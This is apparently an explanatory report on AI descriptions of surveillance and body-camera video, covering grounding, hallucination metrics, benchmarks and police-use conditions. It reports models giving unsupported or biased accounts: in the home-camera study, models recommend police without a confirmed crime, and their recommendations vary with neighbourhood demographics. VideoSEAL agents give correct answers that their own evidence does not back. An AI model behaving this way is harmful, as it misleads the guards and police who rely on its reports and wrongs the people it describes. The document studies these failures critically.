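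Follow-up questions are a stronger reply. Asking "Is there a vehicle nearby?" would bring up the van. The guard has to think to ask, but designers can build in standard questions, and *BodyCam-VQA* (2026) combines captions of body-camera video with automatically generated probe questions. The model also has to answer the question it is asked. Participants in the Berlin workshop complained that Video-LLaMA often just described the video again, although newer models follow instructions much better. The images must also still be available, because a live system that has replaced older video with its own text summaries can't look for a van that the summary omits.

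### Judgements that read like observations

"A man is standing by a door" describes something a camera can record. "A man is loitering by a door" adds that he has no good reason to be there, and "forcing a door" implies that he isn't supposed to get in. Purpose and permission are usually invisible, but the sentences have the same form, so a guard may assume that the system detected the loitering in the same way as the door. "Loitering" and "forcing" express judgements by definition, but whether guards mistake those judgements for observations is an empirical question. Participants in the Berlin workshop felt that verbs mattered a great deal, and that "throwing" and "putting down" led to different understandings of a scene.

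Researchers often request such judgements. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) includes one prompt for only the actions in a clip and another with fourteen categories to choose from. The second defines burglary as "Unauthorized intrusion to commit theft", but a clip may not show that the entry was unauthorised or that the person planned to steal. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the model to use its own knowledge of deviant behaviour and to reply with a single digit, without its reasoning, so an operator of such a system could not read the standard the model applied.

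Designers can also shift the standard a model uses to judge a scene. Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, found that models tend to interpret scenes as normal and so miss crimes. They added a final step that biases the reasoning towards crime. On low-resolution footage, this raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed events and false alarms, by 11.8 percentage points. The bias may be worthwhile, but a guard who reads "loitering" should know that the system was designed to lean towards seeing crime.

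### The home-camera study

Jain and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how models make these judgements. They took 928 short videos that owners of Amazon's Ring cameras in the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had shared publicly in 2019. Each video showed one person, and paid annotators labelled what that person was doing. In 39% of the videos, it was an actual or attempted theft or break-in. The researchers gave up to ten frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked in separate prompts whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called, and ran each prompt three times.

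| Model | Answered that a crime was happening | Recommended police when the video showed a crime | Recommended police when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (excluding refusals) | 0.5% | 39% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 58% | 38% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 47% | 43% |

The models almost never confirmed a crime but often recommended calling the police, a pattern Jain and colleagues call norm inconsistency. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about four times in five, so its figures come from far fewer videos. The question also changed how GPT-4 described one video, in which the annotators saw a visitor waiting at the door for a reply. When asked about a crime, GPT-4 described the person as "simply standing near the door, checking or reading some papers". When asked about the police, it described the same person as "suspiciously lingering around the entrance" and going through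 what looked like someone else's mail.

Other things being equal, the models were also 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police at night. GPT-4 and Gemini recommended it less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents, although the prompts did not mention the neighbourhood. Gemini's phrase "casing the property" and Claude's "lurking" were more typical of areas where most residents were not white. In MIT LIDS's *AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance*, Jain suggests that the models may have learned only "arbitrary patterns or noise". But all three models recommended calling the police more often at night, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

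Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable, since a resident might report a stranger who is behaving oddly without being sure that a crime is under way. Claude's recommendations are harder to defend because they hardly differed between videos with and without a crime. Both prompts also described the person as "unfamiliar", which the footage could not show and which may have encouraged suspicion. Jain and colleagues doubted that residents would call the police as often as Gemini and Claude recommended, but they did not test this.

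The three models are long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with current ones. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still uses the waiting visitor as its example of norm inconsistency. The later evidence comes from different tasks:

- Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PaSBench-Video*, tested 13 models on warning of accidents. Claude Opus 4.7 issued warnings on 23% of the harmless home and surveillance clips.
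- Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed eight models cropped photographs of faces and asked, among other things, whether the person was a security threat, to which the right answer was "Cannot tell". On the legal questions as a whole, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 86% of the time and Llama 3.2 Vision 7%. Qwen3-VL scored 46%, well below the 83% of its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL.
- *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) covers eleven language models that read transcripts of emergency calls. Describing the suspect as a Black man made no clear difference in three of five scenarios, and had small effects in opposite directions in the other two.

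Unsupported suspicion therefore still occurs in models newer than those from 2024, but it varies so much between models that a buyer would have to test the particular one.

People also make this kind of judgement, and for some words they agree so closely that the judgement is almost an observation. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), two annotators separately judged whether 30 clips warranted review for violence and agreed on 29. "Fighting" is probably a safe word. "Loitering" and "forcing" are riskier because they depend on why the man is at the door and whether he is allowed to be there. A designer could have the system write "a man is pulling at a door with a metal object" and let the guard, who may know the contractor, interpret it.

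## The case for tying each statement to the footage

Some researchers accept machine descriptions only if every statement is tied to the part of the footage it describes, which is called visual grounding. The dock alert would then come with boxes around the man, the door and the object in his hands, and a link to the relevant few seconds of video. The guard would use the sentence to find the right place in the footage and then judge the scene by looking at it, so a wrong word would do less harm.

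*HKVLM* (2026) sets out a strict version, in which a system may name something only if it can also supply a region of the image that supports the name. Its term for this is "referential faithfulness", which differs from faithfulness to whatever produced the verdict. A system can enforce the rule by dropping every name that lacks a region, but a stricter filter also drops true statements. If the van is half out of the frame, the filter may remove any mention of it, and the guard loses the best clue that this is a delivery.

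### Pointing to pixels and seconds

A vision-language model can output a location much as it outputs a word. In an example from *Youtu-VL* (2026), the model receives a request for the region that fits "the person bottom left" and outputs two corners of a rectangle, (155, 154) and (221, 206). Such boxes are crude because they also include whatever lies around the object. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (Asres, Jiao and Omlin, 2026) compares boxes with masks, which follow an object's outline, and heat maps, which score every pixel. For video, a program such as SAM 2 can take a box from one frame and follow the object through the clip, producing a mask for each frame. This series of masks is called a track.

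Other links point to a moment in the footage. Mustafa and Husain's police body-camera system gives each event a time interval, which they call its "evidence anchor". *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) puts a citation after each claim to show whether the evidence is visual or audible and when it occurs, for example "(visual, 0:15)". It also includes a prompt that adds missing citations to a finished text without otherwise changing it. A citation added this way can help a reader find the footage, but it played no part in producing the claim. *EG-VQA* (2026) requires the model to list time-stamped segments before it reasons and answers, so the evidence can at least influence both steps.

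A link can also lead to the wrong moment, even when the answer is plausible. The survey *Agentic Video Understanding* (2026) warns of this and recommends that systems also record negative evidence, meaning the segments they inspected that failed to support a competing explanation. For the dock, that would include the seconds when the man stands beside the door and the door doesn't move.

### Looking again before citing

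Some systems must go back to the video before citing it. The agent in *SEEK-VAU* (2026) scans the whole timeline, searches for evidence, tests a hypothesis, and is supposed to reach a conclusion only when the evidence is sufficient. *AgenticVAU* (2026) describes agents that re-inspect a segment to confirm or reject a possible event and to make its start and end times more precise.

Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026), in *OmniEye*, describe a system for police body-camera footage that turns this into a hard rule. OmniEye cuts each recording into 30-second windows that overlap by five seconds. An open model processes 30 frames and the sound from each window, then stores a description, a transcript and flags such as "weapon drawn". When a reviewer asks a question, an agent searches these records for candidate windows and runs the model again on the original frames and sound, this time with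 the question in the prompt. A filter then applies the rule:

valid citations = citations in the draft answer ∩ windows re-examined for this question

The filter deletes any citation to a window of footage that the agent did not re-examine, along with any claim that depended on it. In the team's worked example, a reviewer asks whether any officer drew a firearm during a shift. The search returns nine windows, and the agent re-examines six, the limit for one question. The model's answers are four yes, one no and one unsure. The draft cites five windows, but the agent never re-examined one of them, so the reviewer receives four citations, each of which opens its 30 seconds of footage. The reviewer can't take four as the full count, because three of the nine windows remain unexamined.

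The rule ensures that the model processed the cited footage again, but the model can make the same mistake twice. Keita and colleagues tried the system on two recordings with an eight-question police review form. All sixteen answers cited footage, but they did not report whether the footage supported the answers. The police department in Rochester, New York, is introducing the system in stages and does not yet use it daily.

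How a system rechecks its claims against the footage may matter a great deal. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, tested 40 claims about a short animated film. A small vision model, given each claim with its frame and asked whether the frame supported the claim, accepted all 40, including one about a blue car in a film without cars. Kumar then had the model caption each frame without access to the claim, and compared the caption with the claim using a second model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This method flagged 11 of the 14 claims that came from questions with a false premise, and the other three turned out to be true. It flagged none of the 19 claims from ordinary factual questions. With a general chat model as the judge, the method flagged everything or nothing, depending on the wording of the prompt.

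One cartoon and a few small models are thin evidence, but the lesson is easy to apply at the dock. Asking "is he forcing the door with a crowbar?" encourages a yes, so the system should instead request a fresh description of the clip and compare it with the alert. OmniEye's firearm check is closer to the method that failed because it asks directly whether a firearm is drawn, although it uses a larger model and allows "unsure" as an answer.

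Searching for longer doesn't solve the problem either. In *VideoSEAL*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents answering questions about long videos often gave correct answers that their own evidence didn't support. As searches grew longer, the share of agents that had opened the right part of the video levelled off, while the share whose answers followed from what they had found there fell. Training that rewarded only correct answers widened the gap between how often agents were right and how often their evidence supported their answers. They propose having one model search and another inspect the footage, and allowing no answer until the inspector approves the evidence. *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (2026) counts cited clips as sufficient only if an independent model can work out the answer from them alone. A dock system could give a second model only the cited seconds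 and ask what the man is doing.

### AnomGround

A description can be right while its bounding box surrounds the wrong person. *Who Did What to Whom and Where Is It Grounded?* (Song, Chon and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnomGround, a benchmark designed to catch this error. It contains 412 clips of unusual events from six collections (Ped1, Ped2, Avenue, ShanghaiTech, UCF-Crime and MSAD), which cover pedestrians, campuses, traffic and crime.

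Seven trained annotators marked the participants in each event as acting or affected. An acting participant performs the unusual action or is its visible source, and an affected participant is acted on. In "three people attack a man", three participants are acting and one is affected. Objects count as participants too, so a dropped bag can be affected. SAM 2 extended these markings into tracks, and the annotators checked every frame. Each clip has a caption for the event, and each participant has one caption for appearance and one for movement. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview drafted the captions and the annotators corrected them, so the drafts may have influenced their judgement. The finished annotations include 763 tracks, 228,190 masks and 1,938 captions.

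The scoring combines two measurements. A language model compares the generated caption with the reference and gives it a similarity score, Cap, between 0 and 1. The location score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct masks share divided by the total area they cover. Two masks of 100 pixels that share 20 cover 180 in total, so their IoU is 0.11. The joint score, called GCC, gives credit for a caption only if the masks for every role in the clip reach a threshold τ:

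GCC@τ = (1/N) Σ Capᵢ × [lowest IoU in clip i ≥ τ]

N is the number of clips, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The full rule also requires some overlap, because a frame where both masks are empty counts as a perfect match.

Suppose two models each describe two clips of a man forcing a door, with τ set at 0.1:

| | Caption score | IoU for the man | IoU for the door | Credit |
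|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, clip 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Model A, clip 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Model B, clip 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Model B, clip 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Model A scores higher on captions alone, averaging 0.75 to Model B's 0.60. But Model A put the door in the wrong place in clip 1, so it gets no credit for that caption and its joint score is only 0.35. Model B's joint score is still 0.60.

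Song and colleagues found a milder reversal of this kind between two real models, each paired with SAM 2. Qwen3.5-9B scored higher than Qwen3-VL-8B for its event captions, 45.5 to 44.0 on a 100-point scale, but Qwen3-VL led on the joint score, 33.7 to 33.2 at a threshold of 0.1. Qwen3-VL's masks fitted better, so its lead grew to 20.9 against 18.6 when the researchers averaged over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. On a stricter version of the score, which also checks that the model has assigned the right roles and located every individual, Qwen3.5 was slightly ahead at 0.1 but not on average. The two models are therefore close, and their ranking depends on how precise the masks need to be. The difference was clearer between Qwen3-VL and an older model, InternVL3-8B. Both scored 24.9 for describing participants' appearance, but Qwen3-VL's joint score was 19.3 and InternVL3's was 11.0.

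All eight models the team tested were worse at locating affected participants than acting ones. For captions of movement, Qwen3-VL's joint score was 27.9 for acting participants and 12.4 for affected ones. At the dock, such a model would probably find the man more reliably than the door, but the guard needs to watch the door to tell whether anyone is forcing it. A mask can also overlap well with a group while missing some of its members. In clips where several participants shared a role, Qwen3-VL passed the group check 58.6% of the time, but only 15.7% when every individual also had to pass.

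The benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would describe an ordinary delivery as a break-in and draw a box around an object as evidence, which is a large gap for a buyer of monitoring systems. Every clip contained an unusual event, and the prompts said so. The models were also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and received at most eight frames per clip.

### Conditions for police use

Mustafa and Husain, at the University of Surrey, argue that police should use AI descriptions of video only under three conditions. They measured something relevant to each one:

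| Condition | Meaning | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | People can trace each claim to the footage | Whether the recording supports each event, and how accurate its times are |
| Failure visibility | People can see where the system fails | Results for long, edited and noisy recordings separately |
| Contestability | People can challenge a claim | Whether the system attributes speech to the right speaker |

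They call these conditions design goals and did not test whether anyone could trace, notice or challenge an error. The measure for contestability is especially narrow. By their own account, contesting a claim requires knowing that software generated it and having the cited footage, the model version, the log and the system's error rates. The police hold all of this, and a defendant gets it only through legal disclosure. The contractor at the dock could be worse off, because he may never learn that a warehouse log describes him as a burglar.

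They also propose two readiness levels for tasks. At the Assistive level, a person checks the output before relying on it, while the Verify level requires them to check every output they use against the source. They place a tool that matches photographs of knives to a catalogue at the Assistive level, where an analyst can compare the suggested match with the knife itself. Body-camera descriptions belong at the Verify level because even the best system they tested reported events that the footage didn't support. They concede that so much checking may only shift the work of review. Nobody has validated the levels in practice, but they could be a sensible way to divide the checking at the dock. The guard could treat an alert as a prompt to look at the screen, but would have to verify any sentence before repeating it to the police.

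### What a correct link leaves open

A box around the right object doesn't prove that the object caused the verdict. In the system that Asres and colleagues built, a lightweight detector raises the alert, and other models then produce a category, heat map and description. The heat map shows which pixels made CLIP match the picture to the category's text. It could highlight the pipe even if the detector had reacted only to movement after midnight. The models that scored best on AnomGround also wrote the caption before drawing the boxes, so a box shows where the model places what it has already named.

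Finding out what caused a model's answer takes an experiment. *Where To Look?* (2026) points out that good performance on a task doesn't establish that a model used the relevant part of the image. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports an audit that checked medical models by hiding patches of chest X-rays one at a time, to see whether the highlighted areas affected the answer. Every vision-language model failed at least one of the audit's three tests, while ordinary X-ray classifiers passed them all.

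Privacy measures can also weaken the link between a statement and the footage. Asres and colleagues' system covers people with a solid colour before the detector or the explanation models process the video. A guard who saw only that version couldn't recognise the contractor. The colour could also hide whatever he was carrying, so the team added a step that keeps overlapping objects such as weapons visible.

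Checking links takes attention. If a guard receives 60 alerts in a shift, each with three links that take ten seconds to check, the checking takes half an hour. Superfluous boxes add to that time. When describing appearance, Qwen3.5 produced 1.4 tracks per clip that matched no real participant, compared with 0.4 for Qwen3-VL. Mustafa and Husain warn that a time link makes checking easy but can also make a wrong output look as though someone has already checked it, though they did not study reviewers' behaviour. There is some evidence that heat maps reduce over-reliance on text, but a link can help correct errors only if someone opens it.

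Fixed vocabularies make linked events easier to search and count, but they can lose anything the designers didn't expect. Mustafa and Husain's software assigns each event to one of 16 types, such as Taser use or a roadside stop, or marks it "unmapped" and leaves it out of the matching. OmniEye sorts windows into "boring", "could be interesting" and "must absolutely watch", and if the model produces any other label, the software substitutes the nearest of the three. The two people who annotated 500 windows for comparison could also choose "unable to assess". One used it for 34 windows and the other for 23, often because something blocked the camera or the picture was too dark. A reviewer who skipped everything labelled "boring" would have missed 147 of the 278 windows that one annotator considered worth reviewing.

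Keita and colleagues therefore use the categories only to decide what to review first. They keep the free-text descriptions searchable, and when a reviewer asks about something outside the system's catalogue of events, the software builds a search from the reviewer's own words. Controlled English has a similar weakness. A dock system whose list contains "intrusion", "theft" and "loitering" but not "delivery" has no correct label for the contractor, even if it draws the box accurately.

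### The linked alert at the dock

Links to the footage help the guard check some parts of the dock alert more than others. The guard can check "crowbar" at once from the box around the object, if the picture is sharp enough. "Forcing" needs a stretch of video, because the guard has to see whether the door or its frame moves, and a still image of a man beside a door can't show that. The verdict "intrusion" depends on whether the man had permission, so the system should leave it unlinked and mark it for the guard to decide.

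The alert doesn't mention the van, so whether the guard notices it depends on what the links open. A tight crop of the man's hands would leave out the van, while the full frame with the boxes drawn on top would give the guard a chance to spot it.

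## How accurate machine descriptions of scenes are

How often a guard needs to check the video behind an alert depends on how often alerts are wrong. A system that rarely invents details may still leave out half of what happened, so researchers need to measure the two errors separately. Several of the best-known measures were developed for descriptions of photographs, and they miss mistakes that would matter when monitoring a loading dock.

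### Comparing a caption with a reference

For years, researchers mostly scored a machine's caption by comparing it with captions that people had written for the same picture. Suppose a person has described the dock clip as "a man is carrying a pipe from a van to a door". The machine caption "a man is carrying a crowbar from a van to a door" matches 11 of the 12 words in this reference, so it will score high on a measure that counts shared words. "Someone unloads a length of tubing near the entrance" is accurate but will score low, because the only word it shares with the reference is "a".

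Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, point out that common scores for image captions measure only similarity to reference captions and may miss whether a caption fits the picture. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) lists CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE as popular scores that penalise invented objects too lightly.

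Long descriptions can also contain the right details but attach them to the wrong things. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) compares two descriptions of an artwork in which a man on the right is pouring water. The worse description places him in the centre, yet it scored higher on six established metrics, including CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE. SPICE breaks a text down into objects and attributes but doesn't account for which attribute belongs to which object. A score like that might not drop if a police report swapped the attacker and the victim.

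### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed a measure called CHAIR, which counts the objects in a caption that are not in the picture. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

A program matches the words of a caption to a fixed list of object types, so that "player" counts as a person. It then checks whether people outlined each object in the picture or mentioned it in their own captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both the outlines and the captions, because with only one the program counted some real objects as invented.

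Suppose a system writes two captions for the dock, "a man with a baseball bat is standing beside a van" and "a man is standing beside a van". Together they mention objects five times, and only the bat is invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/5, or 0.2. One of the two captions contains an invented object, so CHAIRₛ is 0.5.

CHAIR's original list has 80 everyday objects. It includes baseball bats but not crowbars or doors, so "a man is forcing a door with a crowbar" would get a perfect score for any picture of a man. CHAIR also ignores actions, so "forcing" can never count as an error. It doesn't penalise omissions either, so a system could do well by writing "a man" every time. Researchers still use it for photographs. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to captions from models prompted to describe an image in detail.

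### Marking mistakes and omissions word by word

PoSh, Ananthram and colleagues' measure, covers omissions as well as mistakes and marks the words responsible. It needs a reference description written by an expert. Software turns both the reference and the machine's description into scene graphs, which list the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The graph for "A man is forcing a door with a crowbar" would list a man, a door and a crowbar, with links showing that the man is forcing the door and using the crowbar to do it.

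A language model then rates, from 1 to 5, how far the other text describes each item. If the reference reads "a man is unloading a pipe from a van", PoSh should mark "forcing" and "crowbar" as mistakes in the description, and "pipe" and "van" as omissions from it. It would probably mark "door" as a mistake too, even though the door is in plain view, because it compares the two texts and never processes the picture. The overall scores are averages:

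mistakes = average rating of the description's items against the reference

omissions = average rating of the reference's items against the description

Despite the names, a higher number is better for both.

To test PoSh, Ananthram and colleagues recruited 24 art history students to judge descriptions of 100 works from the US National Gallery of Art. Marking the errors in one description took a student 18 minutes on average, while PoSh takes about two seconds. When the students compared two descriptions for overall quality, PoSh agreed with them 70.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for SPICE. It was much weaker at finding the exact words that were wrong, with an F1 score for mistakes of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for marking words at random. PoSh is therefore more useful for comparing models than for highlighting doubtful words in a guard's alert. It also needs an expert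 reference description, which a live alert doesn't have.

The students found that most of the models made few mistakes but left out a lot. GPT-4o, the best of the four they judged, covered only 50.1% of the visual information in the experts' descriptions. Those descriptions run to about 250 words and are meant for people who can't see the artwork, so a guard would probably not want all of that detail. But reducing omissions can increase mistakes. When Ananthram and colleagues trained a small model to raise its PoSh score, its descriptions left out less than those of a model trained in the ordinary way but contained more mistakes.

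### Twenty-seven British police recordings

For monitoring footage, the most direct measure is the share of reported events that the recording doesn't support:

U = unsupported events ÷ all reported events

A judge can check a description's accuracy by comparing each event in it with the recording, which requires no reference description. Mustafa and Husain at the University of Surrey used this method on their 27 body-camera recordings, which came from 16 police forces and lasted 118 minutes in total.

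Their pipeline first divides a recording into chapters. In each chapter, a model called NarrativeBridge describes events from the video frames and gives each one a start and end time, while a second model, PAL, transcribes the sound. GPT-5 then combines the two outputs, working only from text. It assigns the event types and determines who did what to whom. It is not allowed to add, remove or retime events, so any event that NarrativeBridge invents stays in the record.

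Mustafa and Husain compared this pipeline with three general models that process pictures and sound together, and passed the models' output through the same GPT-5 step. Their prompt told the models to report uncertainty rather than guess, and not to invent events to complete the story.

The judge was another model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, which received the recording and one reported event at a time. To check the judge, two people labelled 100 of the events without knowing which system had produced them or what the judge had decided. The judge's decisions matched the labels they settled on for 96 events. It accepted one of the 25 events they had rejected, but with a sample that small, the true rate of such errors could be almost one in five.

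| System | Event F1 | Events unsupported | Utterances not given to the right speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrey pipeline | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% |

The F1 score counts a reported event as correct if it has the same type as a real event and their time intervals overlap with an intersection over union of at least 0.3. The best pipeline scores about 63 on a 100-point scale, which is what a system would get if it reported nine events for a recording that contains ten, and six of the nine were correct (2 × 6 ÷ (9 + 10)).

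"Unsupported" events include those that the recording only partly supports, those too unclear to judge, and duplicates, as well as invented ones. Of the 25 events that people rejected, they labelled 15 as unsupported, five as partly supported and five as uncertain. A reader still can't rely on any of these events without checking the footage.

The errors add up over a long report. If each event in a ten-event report has a 13.6% chance of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, the chance that the report contains at least one is

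1 − (1 − 0.136)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.864¹⁰ ≈ 0.77, or about 77%.

For a ten-event report to have only a 5% chance of containing an error, the system would need an error rate of about 0.5% per event, assuming errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, since a dark or noisy recording is likely to cause several at once. At the same error rate, fewer reports would then contain errors, but those that did would contain more.

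The best pipeline got the words mostly right, with a word error rate of 5.7%, but it either missed more than a quarter of the utterances or gave them the wrong speaker role (officer, member of the public or someone else). Mustafa and Husain count attributing a threat to the wrong person among the worst errors for a suspect. *BodyCam-VQA* describes one cause of speaker errors. The officer wearing the camera is usually out of view, so the picture offers little help in identifying who is talking. Researchers at Northeastern University also found that AI transcription of body-camera footage often gets the speakers wrong, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026).

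A dock camera may not record sound. Without the PAL transcript, the Surrey pipeline's F1 fell to 56.5, but the share of unsupported events hardly changed, at 13.9%. All the systems did worse on long recordings. The Surrey pipeline scored 68.3 on recordings under two minutes, 53.0 on those over five minutes, and 49.7 on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise.

Mustafa and Husain call the collection a pilot stress test. News outlets had published 24 of the 27 recordings, so violent and disputed incidents are much more common in it than in everyday police work. Some of the videos had also been edited, and the models' training data may have included them or news reports about them. The team ran each system once and gave no confidence intervals. They designed their prompts using the same recordings, and the reference events began as drafts by other models, so a 2.5-point lead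 over Gemini is weak evidence of which system is better. The drafts can distort the F1 scores but not the unsupported rate, which the judge determines without them.

In the same paper, performance fell under difficult conditions even on a simpler task. The team's knife-matching tool, which British police do use, scored 85.7 out of 100 on moderately difficult photographs but 63.4 on a harder set that included many from real investigations.

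### American body cameras

A larger study, *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026), tested more basic skills. Its benchmark uses public body-camera videos with labels for each second. The models had to classify what was happening and answer multiple-choice questions.

Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes the study's benchmark, which contains 185 hours of footage from police in Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical attention. The team tested 12 models. The most accurate were right about one-minute clips roughly 77% of the time, and the least accurate were right 11% of the time.

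An average can hide poor results on the events that matter most. Officers rarely draw their weapons, so a model could miss every drawn weapon and still do well overall. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to recognise "Weapon Out".

The models that Princeton Engineering names, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The team also didn't test the specialised products that police departments buy. Footage from a fixed dock camera should be easier to interpret than footage from a worn one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a worn camera moves with the body and that the wearer's hands often hide the object they are holding.

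Chung told Princeton Engineering that even 95% accuracy would be too low for real use. That standard seems right for descriptions that go straight into a police record, but it is too strict for a system that only helps people choose what to watch. Mustafa and Husain cite a year-long trial in London that produced 12,212 hours of video, which prosecutors and investigators were often unable to view. All the systems they tested processed a minute of footage in under 39 seconds. If nobody would otherwise watch a recording, a description that includes most of the events is an improvement, as long as someone checks the footage before acting on it.

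People's written accounts can also be inaccurate. *BodyCam-VQA* cites a 2022 experiment on police reports in which people who hadn't reviewed the video were almost four times as likely to make at least one factual error as those who had. But none of these studies had people describe the same clips from scratch, so it isn't clear whether machines make more or fewer errors than people do.

### Overlooked evidence

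*BodyCam-VQA*, by researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the body-camera maker Axon, measures mistakes and omissions separately. The team split 40 videos from Chicago's police oversight office into 359 one-minute clips. People checked how many statements in each machine description were correct, and two language models checked how many important events from a human-reviewed list the description included.

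The team also tried to reduce omissions by asking follow-up questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash first describes the clip, and software sorts the details into a structured list. A second model turns the list into questions such as "Are additional officers present?" Gemini then processes the video again to answer them and writes a new description that includes the answers.

| Method | Statements correct | Important events included |
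|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, no questions | 86% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no questions | 86% | 51% |
| Gemini, with its own questions | 89% | 62% |
| Gemini, with questions from Qwen3-4B | 78% | 49% |
| Gemini, with questions from Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 91% | 55% |

When asked no questions, Qwen3-VL and Gemini were equally accurate, but Qwen3-VL included only half as many of the important events. Good questions improved both accuracy and coverage of important events. Poor questions made the descriptions less accurate than they were with no questions, perhaps because they asked for details that Gemini couldn't make out.

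Gemini was also one of the two models that scored completeness, so it was partly grading its own descriptions. The other, DeepSeek V3.2, gave similar scores: 50% for Gemini's plain descriptions and 59% for those with its own questions. The clips came from high-action videos, and each description covered only a minute, so the results may not apply to a quiet dock or a whole night's log.

### Kinds of error

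The overall figures combine errors that would affect a guard in different ways.

**Invented objects.** In a blog post, the GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage from around the world, describes how Google's Gemini listed a JPMorgan logo that wasn't in the video. When prompted for a reason, Gemini generated the explanation that its training data often linked presidential economic briefings with large banks. The GDELT Project cautions that this may only be a plausible string of words. If it is true, the same mechanism could cause a system to report that a man at a warehouse door at night is holding a crowbar when he isn't. Objects that look alike also cause errors. In some photographs, the Surrey knife-matching tool responded to other metal objects, such as axes and knuckledusters.

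Omissions were the most common errors in *BodyCam-VQA*. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out about half of the important events when it described a clip without follow-up questions. In one clip of a chase and a struggle, its first description mentioned only one officer. Follow-up questions brought out signs that others were there, which changes how a reader would judge the use of force.

**Counting.** Another clip from the same work shows police at night around a civilian lying on the ground. About five officers were there, including the one wearing the camera. Gemini's plain description miscounted both the officers and the flashlights. At the dock, a similar mistake could leave one guard facing three intruders.

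**Spatial relations.** For the same clip, the version with follow-up questions was longer, but it put the scene in the adjacent yard instead of the one where the officers were standing, and it got the siding of a house wrong. The system with specially trained questions described this clip best. Its only error was saying that the officer wearing the camera had a flashlight. Errors about location matter because a guard may need to know whether someone is inside or outside a door to tell a burglary from a delivery.

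A false denial, such as "there is no vehicle nearby", gives the guard a reason not to look. CHAIR can't detect this error and may penalise a true denial, because a program that matches words counts "there is no dog" as a mention of a dog. The nearest evidence comes from InteractionBench, where the JD.com system usually responded even when the event never happened. This suggests the model is poor at recognising when something is absent, but it doesn't show how often written descriptions contain false denials.

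The order of events can change what a description suggests. "He opened the door and then picked up the bar" suggests a delivery more than the reverse order does. Mustafa and Husain didn't score order, but they measured timing. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a real event, the interval it gave had an average intersection over union of 0.35 with the correct one. For two ten-second intervals, that means a shift of nearly five seconds, enough to reverse two actions that happen close together. This average also leaves out the worst cases, because an event whose interval overlaps too little counts as missed.

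Some of these errors are much easier to fix than others. A guard who opens the clip can count the people in it immediately, but has to watch longer to work out the order of events.

### Descriptions for a later reader

Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader needs to do. In a system like Cerberus, the reader is a second model that computes the verdict from the text. Gkountouras and Titov (2025) argue in *Clarification as Supervision* that models learn to write captions for people and so often omit the precise details that another model needs. A guard can understand "a man with a long object by the door", but a program that applies the site's rules may also need the time, the door number and the name on the van.

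It is hard to train a model to include every detail a reader will need, because nobody can list those details in advance. The usual approach is to reward the captioning model when a second model answers correctly from the caption. But a caption that lacks one crucial detail then gets the same zero reward as a useless one, so the captioning model learns little from either.

Gkountouras and Titov therefore let the second model ask for clarification during training. If it asks, a fixed copy of the original captioning model answers, so the model in training can improve only by writing a better first caption. The reward is:

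- 1 if the second model gets the right answer from the first caption alone
- 0.7 if it gets the right answer after asking for clarification
- 0 if its answer is wrong

If the first caption of the dock scene left out the van, the second model might generate a question about whether a vehicle was nearby. If the second model then correctly identified the scene as a delivery, the captioning model would earn 0.7 points. It could earn the full point only if its first caption mentioned the van.

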